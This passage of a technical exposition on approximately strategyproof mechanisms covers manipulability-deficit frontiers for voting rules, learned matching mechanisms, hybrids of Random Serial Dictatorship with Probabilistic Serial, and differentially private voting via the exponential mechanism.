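With three voters, three alternatives and the plurality score, the strategyproof end of the frontier is Random Dictatorship, which has a deficit of 1/9. The other end is Uniform Plurality, which has a deficit of 0 and a manipulability of 1/3. Mennle and Seuken show that the frontier is the straight line between these two points.

To see why nothing lies below the line, suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. We can consider only anonymous and neutral mechanisms without loss of generality, and these must elect each alternative with probability 1/3 here. Now let voter 1 report b > a > c instead. This lie can raise the probability that voter 1 gets a or b, its true top two choices, by at most ε, so c is still elected with probability at least 1/3 − ε.

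At the new profile, b has two of the three first places and c has one. Even if b gets all the remaining probability, the expected score is

(2/3) × (2/3 + ε) + (1/3) × (1/3 − ε) = 5/9 + ε/3

The best possible score is 2/3, so the deficit is at least 1/9 − ε/3. A hybrid that runs Uniform Plurality with probability 3ε and Random Dictatorship otherwise attains this minimum, so it is optimal. Mennle and Seuken do this calculation at ε = 1/6 and get the rest of the line from convexity.

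A designer who wants to halve the deficit, from 0.11 to 0.06, has to accept a manipulability of 1/6, which is high. Small increases in manipulability don't reduce the deficit at an especially good rate here. Random Dictatorship is the better choice if the designer considers one unit of manipulability more than 1/3 as bad as one unit of deficit, and Uniform Plurality is better if they consider it less than 1/3 as bad.

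### A frontier with bends: avoiding last choices

With the veto score, which favours alternatives that few voters rank last, the mechanisms at the two ends of the trade-off are again familiar rules. Random Duple is the best strategyproof mechanism, with a deficit of 2/9. Uniform Veto has a deficit of 0 and a manipulability of 1/2.

No zero-deficit mechanism has lower manipulability than that. Suppose two voters rank a > b > c and the third ranks b > a > c. A zero-deficit mechanism can elect only a or b, since everyone ranks c last. If a wins with probability 1/2 or more, the third voter can falsely rank a last, and b then wins for certain because it is the only alternative that nobody ranks last. If a wins with a lower probability, either of the other two voters can make a win for certain by falsely ranking b last. In both cases, the voter who misreports raises their favourite's chance of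 winning by at least 1/2.

The frontier between these ends isn't a straight line. Mennle and Seuken find supporting bounds at 0, 1/21, 1/12 and 1/2. The table compares the lowest possible deficit at each bound with the deficit of an equally manipulable hybrid of Random Duple and Uniform Veto.

| Manipulability | Lowest deficit | Deficit of the simple hybrid | Deficit removed per unit of manipulability since the previous bound |
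|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/9 (0.222) | 0.222 | |
| 1/21 (0.048) | 10/63 (0.159) | 0.201 | 4/3 |
| 1/12 (0.083) | 5/36 (0.139) | 0.185 | 5/9 |
| 1/2 (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The simple hybrids aren't optimal because they always reduce the deficit by only 4/9 per unit of manipulability, while the first piece of the frontier reduces it by 4/3 per unit. Randomising between Random Duple and Uniform Veto to get the deficit down to 10/63 requires a manipulability of 1/7, three times as much as necessary.

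A designer who considers manipulability a fixed number of times as bad as deficit should choose one of the supporting bounds. If that number is above 4/3, Random Duple is best. Between 5/9 and 4/3 the bound 1/21 is best, between 1/3 and 5/9 the bound 1/12 is best, and below 1/3 Uniform Veto is best. A hybrid is useful when the designer has a hard limit on manipulability, for example because voters would start to lie if they could gain more than 0.05. The best mechanism then uses the optimal mechanism for 1/12 with probability 1/15 and the one for 1/21 otherwise. Its deficit is 0.157, compared with 0.2 for the simple hybrid.

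The improvement comes mainly from profiles where Random Duple does badly. Suppose two voters rank a > b > c and the third ranks c > b > a, so b is the only alternative nobody ranks last. Random Duple elects b with probability 1/3. The optimal mechanism for 1/21 raises this to 11/21, and the one for 1/12 raises it to 7/12.

When all three voters rank a > b > c, the published mechanism for 1/12 elects a, b and c with probabilities 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12, so it sometimes elects the alternative that everyone likes least. If one of the voters falsely reports c > a > b, the probabilities become 8/12, 4/12 and 0. Claiming to like c best thus removes c's chance of winning. This lie raises the voter's expected utility under every utility function that fits their true ranking. The mechanism therefore isn't even weakly strategyproof, and its degree of strategyproofness is 0.

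The program allows this because it limits only the size of the gain. A linear program can have many optimal solutions and the software returns only one, so another optimal mechanism may avoid such lies. A designer can check for one by adding constraints, such as requiring zero probability for any alternative that all voters rank last. For a fixed r, the conditions for r-partial strategyproofness are also linear in the probabilities, so the designer can limit ε and require a minimum degree of strategyproofness in the same program. Either addition may raise the deficit.

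### Finding the bends

Solving the program at evenly spaced values of ε would probably miss the exact bends, and joining the results with straight lines would overestimate the deficit near those bends. Mennle and Seuken wrote a search algorithm that guesses where the bends are, using the fact that a convex curve never falls below the extension of one of its straight pieces.

For the veto goal, the search ran as follows:

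1. It solved the program at 0 and then at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. It stopped there because the points at 0, 1/64 and 1/32 lie on one line, which must be the first piece of the frontier.
2. Extended downwards, this line reaches a deficit of 0 at ε = 1/6. The program gave a deficit of 1/9 there, so the frontier bends somewhere before 1/6.
3. The points at 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2 lie on another line, which crosses the line of the first piece at ε = 1/18. If the frontier had only these two pieces, its deficit at 1/18 would be 4/27, or 0.148. The program gave 25/162, or 0.154, so there is another piece in between.
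4. A run at 3/47 gave a second point on this middle piece and so its slope. Its line crosses the neighbouring lines at 1/21 and 1/12. The program's deficits at both points matched the crossings, which confirmed the two bends and ruled out any others.

The whole search took 12 runs. In general, it needs at most 4K + log₂(1/ε₁) − 1 runs, where K is the number of supporting bounds and ε₁ is the smallest one above 0. For the veto goal, this limit is 19. The number of runs matters because each one requires solving a large program.

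### More voters

Mennle and Seuken also computed the frontiers for three alternatives with 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 voters. For both goals, the curve gets closer to an L shape as the number of voters grows, with the deficit dropping steeply as soon as ε rises above 0 and then staying close to 0. They conjecture that for these two goals, large electorates allow mechanisms that are almost strategyproof and almost always meet the goal.

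If this is right, a small tolerance achieves something that exact strategyproofness can't, because Random Dictatorship's plurality deficit doesn't shrink as the electorate grows. When two thirds of the voters rank a first and the rest split evenly between b and c, its deficit is 1/6 however many voters there are.

The computations cover only five electorate sizes, three alternatives and two goals. Mennle and Seuken leave the proof open. The effect of adding random noise to a voting rule is another reason to expect the L-shape.

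### Shrinking the program with symmetry

The computations for 18 voters relied on symmetry, because the full program has about 3 × 10^14 probabilities and would have been impossible to solve. If the score doesn't depend on the names of voters or alternatives, requiring anonymity and neutrality doesn't raise the lowest deficit. The program then needs only one lottery for each group of profiles that differ only in those names. With three voters and three alternatives, this reduces the 216 profiles to 10.

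| Voters | Alternatives | Probabilities in the full program | Incentive constraints in the full program | Probabilities with symmetry | Incentive constraints with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 648 | 6,480 | 30 | 210 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^16 | 16,914 | 263,340 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 million | 2.7 billion | 16,380 | 1.2 million |
| 7 | 4 | 18 billion | 2 × 10^12 | 339,300 | 33 million |
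| 10 | 4 | 3 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 | 15 million | 1.9 billion |

With three alternatives, symmetry makes the program manageable even for fairly large committees. With four, it becomes difficult to solve at around seven voters. The solver also has to run several times to find the bends in the trade-off curve.

Mennle and Seuken's results hold on any restricted set of profiles, so the same methods work for allocation and for two-sided matching, in which both sides rank each other. The programs are larger there, because each profile needs a probability for every agent-object pair. With four agents and four objects, there are 5.3 million probabilities before any use of symmetry. *Minimizing Instability in Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism Using A Linear Programming Approach* (2025) uses linear programming to reduce instability in matching at the strategyproof end of the frontier.

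### Neural networks in place of the program

When the program is too large to solve even with symmetry, a neural network can replace it. The network takes the rankings as input and returns a lottery. The designer adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower a penalty on randomly drawn profiles, instead of solving for every probability separately.

*Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2021) applied this to markets in which workers and firms rank each other. No mechanism for such markets is both stable and strategyproof for both sides. The paper compared its networks with two standard mechanisms. In deferred acceptance, workers apply to firms in order of preference, and each firm keeps its best applicant so far. This is stable, but firms can gain by lying. In the paper's version of RSD, workers and firms take turns in random order to pick a partner.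 This is strategyproof but unstable, and it can match someone who would rather stay unmatched than have that partner.

One of their examples shows how a firm can gain by misreporting its preferences under deferred acceptance. Three workers apply to three firms, and firm 1 ends up with worker 3, its last choice. If firm 1 instead claims that worker 3 is unacceptable, worker 3 applies to firm 3, which drops worker 1. Worker 1 then applies to firm 1, which gets its first choice.

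The experiments used four workers and four firms. Even if everyone finds everyone else acceptable, this gives 24^8, or about 110 billion, profiles, and symmetry still leaves around 190 million. The penalty was

λ × (instability) + (1 − λ) × (regret)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. An agent's regret at a profile is the largest rise in any of its top-k chances that a lie could produce, which is the quantity that the linear program limits to ε. Instability adds up, over all pairs of a worker and a firm, how much the worker would gain on average by switching to the firm, multiplied by how much the firm would gain by switching to the worker. It is zero for a pair unless both would gain. Both parts of the penalty are averages over agents and profiles. The network's design also guarantees that it never matches anyone with an unacceptable partner.

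Ravindranath and colleagues trained each network for 50,000 rounds of 1,024 random profiles, which took 4.6 hours on one graphics processor, and tested it on 204,800 other profiles. With λ = 0, the network had almost no regret and was about as unstable as RSD. With λ close to 1, it behaved much like deferred acceptance. With λ in between, the networks achieved better combinations of regret and instability than any hybrid of RSD and deferred acceptance.

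When participants' preferences were mostly independent, some networks had much less regret than deferred acceptance and were nearly as stable. When many participants had the same ranking, some networks were much more stable than RSD and had only slightly more regret. For λ of 0.8 or more, participants' average utility was about as high as under deferred acceptance, assuming they report honestly and their utilities are evenly spaced.

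As with the veto goal, simple hybrids of the end points are far from the best choice. A trained network shows that a certain combination is achievable but, unlike the linear program, doesn't prove that nothing better exists, so the true frontier may be lower still.

### Why a low measured gain isn't a guarantee

A network's average regret can be tiny even if its manipulability is high. Suppose that at one profile in 1,000, one of the eight participants can lie to raise their chance of a top-k outcome by 0.5. The average regret is 0.5/(8 × 1,000), or about 0.00006, but ε is 0.5. A low average doesn't prevent manipulation by a participant who can recognise that profile.

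Testing on more profiles helps only partly. If none of 204,800 randomly drawn profiles allowed a profitable lie, we could be 95% confident that such lies exist at fewer than about 15 profiles in a million. That bound does not limit how much a participant could gain at those profiles. It also holds only if real reports follow the same distribution as the test profiles, and they may not, particularly if other participants lie.

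Calculating regret is also slow. Ravindranath and colleagues tried every possible lie for every participant, and they call this the main obstacle to larger markets. A worker can rank four firms in 24 ways, but ten firms in 3.6 million. Checking only some lies would be faster but could miss the best one, making the measured regret too low.

One way to avoid the problem is to use only networks that are strategyproof whatever their weights, so that training can improve the other goal without creating an incentive to lie. Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples*, do this with serial dictatorship. Their mechanism learns from examples of good matchings, can use public information about the agents, and works for any number of them. It predicted matchings better than the alternatives they tested.

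Sun and Yokoo (2026) train a network, *MenuNet*, to offer each agent a personalised menu of probabilities, from which agents choose in sequence. An agent can't gain by lying if its own report has no effect on its menu and it always gets its favourite option from that menu, which is also why RSD is strategyproof. In their experiments, the mechanism caused less envy than RSD and wasted fewer places than deferred acceptance. The experiments cover the trade-off between fairness and waste only at ε = 0, so they don't show how much a small tolerance for manipulation could improve either.

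Researchers have also trained neural networks as voting rules. According to *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026), Anil and Bao's networks learned rules that maximise voters' total welfare and worked for different numbers of voters. Holliday and colleagues, also cited there, found that networks can learn to manipulate existing voting rules, even with limited information about the other votes. The 2026 paper aims to handle both voters who try to manipulate the result and changing numbers of candidates.

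*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of such learned rules, reports that researchers often check them by measuring how frequently they violate a property on sampled profiles. It notes that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to learned rules without lotteries, so training can make successful manipulation rarer but can't eliminate it, except in the cases the theorem exempts.

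A learned rule without lotteries has an ε of 1 if any lie can succeed, however rarely one does in tests. A learned rule can have an ε strictly between 0 and 1 only if it uses lotteries. Proving that this ε is small requires checking every profile or limiting how much probability one report can move.

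## Building compromise mechanisms by mixing and by adding noise

The linear program finds the best mechanism only for small groups, and a trained network has no proven limit on the gain from lying. Two simpler constructions give such a limit for groups of any size. In allocation, a designer can mix RSD with a more efficient mechanism. In voting, the designer can add noise to the choice of winner under a rule that voters could manipulate.

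### Mixing RSD with Probabilistic Serial

A hybrid has to collect the rankings before it randomly chooses which mechanism to run, because agents who knew it had chosen PS would lie whenever lying benefited them.

The three-agent profile shows how mixing affects incentives. Agent 1 ranks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks b, c, a. The table gives agent 1's chances of a, b and c.

| Agent 1's report | RSD | PS | Hybrid with weight β on PS |
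|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (true) | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 5/6 − β/12, 0, 1/6 + β/12 |
| b, a, c (false) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |

If agent 1 values a at 1, b at v and c at 0, lying adds v/3 to its expected value through the new chance of b and subtracts 1/3 − β/12 through the reduced chance of a. Agent 1 therefore prefers the truth when v is at most 1 − β/4. Lying raises agent 1's total chance of getting a or b by β/12, so the agent can never gain more than β/12.

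No other profile with three agents and three objects is worse, so the hybrid's degree of strategyproofness is 1 − β/4 and its manipulability ε is β/12, where β is the share of PS. With 40% PS, the degree is 0.9 and ε is about 0.033.

### When the degree falls gradually

Mennle and Seuken prove that the degree of strategyproofness falls gradually as β rises if the pair of mechanisms meets three conditions:

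1. The mechanism that provides the good incentives, such as RSD, is strategyproof.
2. The more efficient mechanism is upper invariant, so an agent can't change its chances of better objects by rearranging worse ones.
3. If swapping two neighbouring objects in a report doesn't change the agent's lottery under the strategyproof mechanism, it doesn't change it under the more efficient one either.

A designer can then reach any target degree below 1 with some β above 0. Under these conditions, a lie that could help an agent under the efficient mechanism also changes its lottery under RSD, which lowers the agent's chance of getting an object it prefers. An agent within the bound r values that object clearly more than the next one, so the loss has a minimum size. The gain from the efficient mechanism shrinks as β decreases, and for a small enough β the loss outweighs it.

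The guarantee can fail if any one of these conditions is dropped. If the designer replaced RSD with a manipulable mechanism and mixed it with one that ignores all reports, agents who could gain by lying under the manipulable mechanism could still gain under the mixture. If the efficient mechanism isn't upper invariant, mixing in RSD doesn't offset this, because under RSD rearranging worse objects never affects an agent's chances of getting better ones. If a swap helps an agent under the efficient mechanism but changes nothing under RSD, the agent has no loss under RSD to offset the gain from lying.

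PS and the adaptive Boston mechanism both meet the conditions when paired with RSD. Under PS, swapping x and y changes an agent's lottery only if both are still available when the agent finishes eating the objects it prefers to them. Mennle and Seuken prove that in that case some picking order under RSD lets the agent choose between x and y, so the swap changes its RSD lottery too.

### Two pairs that fail at once

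Mixing RSD with the naive Boston mechanism violates the third condition. In an example with six agents and six objects, agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other four rank them c, b, f, d, a, e. If agent 1 reports honestly, it receives object a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/10, d with probability 7/30 and e with probability 1/6 under both mechanisms.

Now suppose agent 1 swaps c and d in its report. Under RSD, this changes nothing, because the other four agents all prefer c to b, so whenever a and b are both gone before agent 1's turn, c is gone too. Under naive Boston, agent 1 no longer applies in round three for c, which was taken in round one. It applies for d instead, a round before anyone else does, so its chance of d rises to 2/5 and its chance of e falls to zero.

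In the hybrid, agent 1's lie moves β/6 of probability from e to d, so agent 1 gains regardless of its utilities. The degree of strategyproofness is therefore 0 for every β above 0, even though ε is at most β times the manipulability of naive Boston.

Rank-value mechanisms fail because they aren't upper invariant. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks c, a, b. A rank-value mechanism gives c to agent 3, and we can assume it tosses a coin to decide whether agent 1 or agent 2 gets a. If agent 1 reports a, c, b instead, agent 1 gets a for certain. Under RSD, the same lie leaves agent 1's chance of a at 1/2 and moves 1/6 of probability from b to c.

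The lie therefore raises agent 1's chance of getting its favourite by β/2 in the hybrid. If agent 1 values a at 1 and c at 0, it gains from lying when it values b at less than 3β/(1 + 2β), which is 0.25 for β = 0.1. Agents with a strong favourite are therefore the ones who gain, although a high degree of strategyproofness is supposed to protect them.

For very small β, a degree of 0 probably overstates the problem. With 1% naive Boston, agent 1 in the six-agent example gains at most 0.0017 by lying, and only if it knows that c will be taken early. But 1% also barely improves efficiency. A share large enough to help honest students would make lying worthwhile for families who know which schools fill up early.

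### Finding the largest share

Suppose a designer has decided on the lowest acceptable degree, r. Mennle and Seuken give a procedure for finding the largest β that keeps the hybrid at or above it:

1. Start with β = 1.
2. Take an agent, a profile and a lie. For each object, subtract the agent's chance after the lie from its honest chance, once under RSD and once under the efficient mechanism.
3. For each K, multiply the difference for the agent's kth choice by r^k and add up the results over the top K choices. Call the sum S for RSD and T for the efficient mechanism.
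4. If T is negative, lower β to S/(S − T) unless it is already lower.
5. Repeat for every agent, profile and lie.

The hybrid's sum, (1 − β)S + βT, must not be negative, and solving for β gives the limit in step 4. At the three-agent profile with r = 0.9 and K = 2, S is 0.9/3 − 0.81/3 = 0.03 and T is 0.9/4 − 0.81/3 = −0.045. The limit is 0.03/0.075 = 0.4, as before.

If both mechanisms are anonymous and neutral, the designer needs to check only one agent with one fixed ranking. With four agents and four objects, this leaves 2,600 combinations of the other agents' rankings and 23 lies for each. With five of each, there are about 9 million combinations and 119 lies, and the designer must compute RSD's exact probabilities for every combination. Mennle and Seuken describe the procedure as proof that the largest β is computable, and leave faster methods to later work.

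### What the mixture gains

With three agents and three objects, a required degree of 0.75 allows pure PS but only one third adaptive Boston, because a hybrid with a share β of adaptive Boston has a degree of 1/(1 + β). With four agents and four objects, Mennle and Seuken computed that the same requirement allows just over 30% PS or 17% adaptive Boston. When there are several copies of each object, PS is harder to manipulate, so its share can be larger.

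They also found that the largest share doesn't rise linearly as the requirement loosens. The first bit of PS or adaptive Boston lowers the degree of strategyproofness the most, so a designer who measures incentives by the degree shouldn't expect to gain much from a very small concession. By contrast, when manipulability is measured by ε, the first unit always reduces the deficit at least as much as any later one.

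In the four-agent profile, the hybrid with 30% PS gives each agent a 44.2% chance of its favourite, compared with 41.7% under RSD and 50% under PS. Designers have to weigh this modest gain against the loss of full strategyproofness.

When PS dominates RSD, as it does here, the hybrid's efficiency is between the two, since the hybrid dominates RSD and PS dominates the hybrid. Each agent's expected utility is higher than under RSD by exactly β times what it would gain from a full switch to PS. The same holds for rank dominance and the total number of points under any points scale. Adaptive Boston is therefore a natural partner for RSD if the designer wants more people to get their top choices. It rank-dominates RSD whenever the two are comparable, apart from rare exceptions that vanish as markets grow.

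Where neither RSD nor PS dominates the other, as at many profiles, Mennle and Seuken guarantee only that RSD doesn't dominate the hybrid and the hybrid doesn't dominate PS. At the three-agent profile, for example, moving from RSD to the hybrid with weight β lowers agent 1's chance of its favourite by β/12 and shifts the same amount of agent 2's probability from its last choice to its second. One agent loses and another gains, so the hybrid is not more efficient than RSD. With three agents, RSD is already ordinally efficient at every profile, so mixing in PS gives up strategyproofness without improving ordinal efficiency.

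A hybrid of two ex-post efficient mechanisms is always ex-post efficient, because every assignment it can produce could have come from one of the two. After the draw, no group of people could all gain by swapping their assignments.

### Approximating a voting rule

In voting, the hybrid of Random Dictatorship and Uniform Plurality is optimal with three voters but a poor choice for a large electorate. Uniform Plurality has a manipulability of 1/2 with four or more voters, so a hybrid with ε = 0.01 can give it a weight of only about 2%, which leaves nearly all of Random Dictatorship's deficit. Birrell and Pass instead spread the effect of each ballot over many possible results, so that no single ballot matters much.

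For any deterministic rule f, an alternative's distance from winning is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for f to elect it. A randomised rule approximates f to within δ if it never elects an alternative whose distance is more than δ.

If f has at least three possible winners and isn't a dictatorship, an approximately strategyproof random rule can't elect f's winner with high probability at every profile. Some voter can then lie and change f's winner from y to x, which the voter prefers. If the random rule elects f's winner with probability at least p at every profile, this lie raises the voter's chance of getting x or something better from at most 1 − p to at least p. This increase of at least 2p − 1 can't exceed ε, so p is at most (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.01, the random rule must miss f's winner almost half the time at some profile. It can still elect f's winner with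 high probability at profiles that aren't close, and the distance measure captures this.

Their construction gives each alternative a weight of 1 − ξ × distance, or 0 if this is negative, and draws the winner in proportion to the weights. Changing one ballot changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes each weight by at most ξ. With m alternatives, setting ξ = ε/(m(m + 1 + ε)) makes the rule ε-approximately strategyproof.

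With three alternatives and ε = 0.001, the weight reaches 0 at a distance of about 12,000 ballots. In an election with 100 million voters, an alternative further than that from winning has no chance of being chosen. Birrell and Pass argue that an error of this size is no worse than the miscounts that already happen in such an election.

A second version uses weights that shrink exponentially with distance. It gives every alternative some chance of winning but does better in moderately close elections. If both rivals are 6,000 ballots from winning, the linear version with ε = 0.001 elects one of them half the time, and the exponential version does so 9% of the time.

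### The threshold near 1/n

For the linear version, the distance at which an alternative can no longer win is proportional to 1/ε. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the number of voters n grows, this distance becomes a negligible share of the electorate. Birrell and Pass conclude that every voting rule has a good approximation in this range. They state that for ε below 1/(nm³), Gibbard's theorem applies again and only mixtures of unilaterals and duples remain. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* attributes a lower threshold, 1/n², to them.

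Their lower threshold is incorrect as stated. A hybrid that runs Uniform Plurality one time in a million and Random Dictatorship otherwise has an ε of at most one in two million, but it isn't strategyproof, so by Gibbard's theorem it isn't such a mixture. The proof fails because it considers only voters whose utilities are evenly spaced, while Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for all utilities.

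A version of the claim still holds, because a rule with ε well below 1/n can't reliably elect the most popular alternative. Suppose 10,000 voters give c 40% of the first places, a 35% and b 25%, and that b's supporters rank b, a, c. If 1,000 of them swap a and b, one after another, a takes the lead with 45% to c's 40%. Each swap leaves c last on the voter's ballot, so it can lower c's chance by at most ε. A rule that elects the leader with probability 99% in both situations must lower c's chance from 0.99 to at most 0.01 over the 1,000 swaps, which requires an ε of at least 0.00098, or about 10/n.

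Below the threshold, a designer can still improve slightly on strategyproof rules, but can't make a candidate with a five-point lead win as reliably as people expect in an election.

### The exponential mechanism

The exponential version applies a general method from McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy, a standard from data protection, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. McSherry and Talwar noticed that this also limits what a person can gain by lying about their data, whatever their utilities are.

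For the plurality goal, the mechanism counts the first places, v_j, of each alternative j and elects j with probability

exp(λ × v_j) / Σ exp(λ × v_i)

where the sum runs over all alternatives. The designer chooses λ. At λ = 0 the draw ignores the ballots, and as λ grows the rule gets closer to plurality voting.

The limit on lying follows from how little one ballot changes. A voter can raise or lower an alternative's count by at most 1, which changes its weight by at most a factor of e^λ. The sum of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so no alternative's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^(2λ). A top-k chance of p therefore rises by at most (e^(2λ) − 1) × p, and

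gain from lying ≤ e^(2λ) − 1

The expected shortfall has a similarly short proof. Let Z be the sum of the weights, and let p_j be the probability of alternative j. Taking logarithms of p_j = exp(λ × v_j)/Z gives ln Z = λ × v_j − ln p_j for each j. If we average over the alternatives with weights p_j, the right side becomes λ times the winner's expected vote count plus the average of −ln p_j, which is never more than ln m. The left side is at least λ times the highest vote count, because Z includes the leader's weight. Hence

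highest vote count − winner's expected vote count ≤ ln(m)/λ

With 10,000 voters, three alternatives and λ = 0.02, the gain from lying is at most 0.041, and the expected shortfall is at most 55 votes, or 0.55% of the electorate. Random Dictatorship's worst shortfall with three alternatives is about 16.7%.

Both limits are loose. An honest voter's favourite is always in their top k, so a lie can only move a vote from one of the top k to another, or out of the top k. The lie therefore multiplies the odds of a top-k outcome by at most e^λ, which raises its probability by at most tanh(λ/4), or about λ/4. For λ = 0.02, this is 0.005, an eighth of the standard limit. The largest shortfall is about 23 votes, when both rivals trail the leader by 73. In the example with five-point leads, the mechanism elects the leader 99% of the time with λ = 0.0092 and an ε of 0.0023, a little over twice the minimum.

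### Large electorates and the L-shape

The shortfall in votes depends only on λ and m, so its share of the electorate shrinks as the electorate grows. The table shows the worst plurality deficit with three alternatives when the designer allows ε = 0.01, which corresponds to λ = 0.04.

| Voters | Exponential mechanism | Random Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
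| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000012 | 0.17 |

The same holds for any ε above 0. If the designer sets λ to ½ ln(1 + ε), the deficit is at most ln(m)/(λn), which goes to zero as n grows. At ε = 0 the deficit does not always go to zero. In the example with 1,000 swaps, c's chance can't change under a strategyproof rule, so the rule's deficit is at least 0.025 in one of the two situations, however many voters there are.

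This proves the plurality half of Mennle and Seuken's conjecture that the frontier becomes L-shaped in large electorates. Replacing λ × v_j with −λ times the number of voters who rank j last proves the veto half in the same way. The argument works for any score to which one ballot contributes at most a fixed multiple of 1/n, including Borda scores. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, call goals with this property insensitive.

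The L-shape doesn't extend to yes-or-no scores, such as whether a rule elects the Condorcet winner, because one ballot can switch them from 0 to 1. The two-profile proof that no strategyproof rule always elects the Condorcet winner also gives a bound for rules with a small tolerance ε. In that proof, c is the Condorcet winner, but voter 1, whose favourite is a, can create a majority cycle by lying. By symmetry, we can assume that a wins with probability at least 1/3 in the cycle. If the rule elects Condorcet winners with probability p, then a wins with probability at most 1 − p when voter 1 is honest, so the lie raises a's chance by at least p − 2/3. The tolerance caps this gain at ε, so p is at most 2/3 + ε.

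Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings doesn't change any pairwise majority, so this limit holds for every odd number of voters from three up. Random Duple already guarantees 2/3 with three alternatives. A tolerance of 0.01 can therefore add at most one percentage point to the guarantee.

A designer can still promise a good result when the election isn't close. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential mechanism to several rules, including the Condorcet rule. It measures closeness by the margin of victory, the smallest number of changed ballots that would alter the result. With three candidates and the same privacy level as λ = 0.02, the mechanism elects the right winner with probability at least 99% whenever the margin is about 300 ballots or more, whatever the size of the electorate.

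Differentially private mechanisms provably can't do much better, since the margin they need grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Approximate strategyproofness is a weaker requirement, so a rule that only limits gains from lying might manage with a smaller margin. The mechanism is also impractical for instant runoff, because computing the margin of victory is NP-hard. Under a standard assumption, no fast private algorithm can match the guarantee for that rule.

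### Small groups and close results

Noise works badly in small groups. Suppose a committee of ten chooses among three options with λ = 0.04, and all ten rank *a* first. The exponential mechanism elects *a* with only 43% probability, while Random Dictatorship would always elect *a*. The exponential mechanism can never reduce an option's probability to zero, even if every voter prefers another one. For this reason, *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) treats differential privacy as incompatible with the voting counterpart of ordinal efficiency, and studies how closely private rules can approach it. The violation is negligible in a large electorate. With 10,000 unanimous voters, the probability that any other option wins is less than one in 10^170.

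People may also refuse to accept a winner chosen by lottery. *How Private Are Commonly-Used Voting Rules?* (2018) dismisses noisy outcomes as unsuitable for most voting applications. The problem is more serious when the result is close. With λ = 0.02 and two serious candidates, one who trails by 500 votes wins about once in 22,000 elections, but one who trails by 50 wins 27% of the time. An error of 50 votes is small, but supporters of the candidate with more votes are unlikely to see it that way, and a recount would confirm that their candidate was ahead.

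The linear version is probably easier to defend in public, because it uses no lottery when the result is clear. With three alternatives and ε = 0.02, an alternative more than about 600 ballots from winning has zero probability of being chosen. Lotteries are much less controversial when people expect them. Schools and housing offices already use them to break ties, so participants in a hybrid of RSD and PS would have to accept little that is new.

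### When honesty hardly matters either

Nissim and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a differentially private mechanism leaves people with little to gain from lying because they have little to gain from any report. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) restates differential privacy as a limit on how much one report can change expected utility, for every possible utility function. The limit applies equally to replacing a lie with the truth, so every strategy is approximately dominant, including voting at random.

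Lying may still be slightly better than honesty. Suppose that of 10,000 voters, about 4,500 each support b and c, and 1,000 support a. With λ = 0.02, a voter who ranks a over b over c gains practically nothing from an honest vote, because a's chance of winning is about 10^−31. Voting for b instead raises b's chance by 0.005. Ordinary plurality voting creates the same incentive to abandon a. Noise replaces a large gain at an exact tie with a tiny gain over a range of close results, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

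If all of a's supporters reason this way, the mechanism scores the alternatives on false ballots, and the small deficit the designer calculated no longer applies. The limit on each voter's gain also rises when voters act together. For a group of t voters with the same ranking, it is tanh(tλ/4), which is 0.05 for ten voters and 0.46 for a hundred.

Nissim and colleagues propose running a second mechanism with a small probability q to repair this. The second mechanism is designed only to penalise lying, without regard to the designer's goal. The hybrid is exactly strategyproof if q times the loss from lying under the second mechanism is at least the possible gain from lying under the exponential mechanism.

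They illustrate this with a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes and lets each person attend their favourite of the two. If it simply chose the pair with the highest total satisfaction, someone might falsely rank their second choice last to help their first choice get funded. Under the repaired scheme, the government usually draws a pair with the exponential mechanism. With a small probability q, it instead draws a pair at random and sends each person to whichever of the two they ranked higher, so a person who lied about their second choice may end up in the programme they like least. For a given q, the expected loss from lying doesn't depend on the population size n, while each person's influence on the exponential draw shrinks as n grows. The government can therefore reduce q as n grows, and the scheme's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

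The repair doesn't work for electing a single winner. The winner is the same for everyone, so the designer can't hold individual voters to their own reports. Nissim and colleagues consider Random Dictatorship as the punishing mechanism, but point out that the loss it guarantees from lying is only on the order of 1/n. In the example with 10,000 voters, suppose b is worth half as much as a to the voter and c is worth nothing. Voting for b gains them 0.0025 under the exponential mechanism and loses them 0.00005 under Random Dictatorship. The designer would have to run Random Dictatorship 98% of the time to make honesty better for this voter, and even more often for voters who like b more.

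A strategyproof component can deter lies much more strongly in allocation, because each agent's own object is at stake. At the three-agent profile, whenever the coin picks RSD, lying lowers agent 1's expected value by a third of the difference between its values for a and b. With 40% PS in the mixture, this loss makes honesty strictly better for agent 1 as long as it values b at less than 0.9 times as much as a.

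## Checking a chosen mechanism against how people behave

Measures of manipulability describe what people could gain by lying, but they do not reliably predict behaviour. Laboratory experiments and field data show that people often miss these gains and often lie when they have nothing to gain.

### Laboratory tests of PS and Boston

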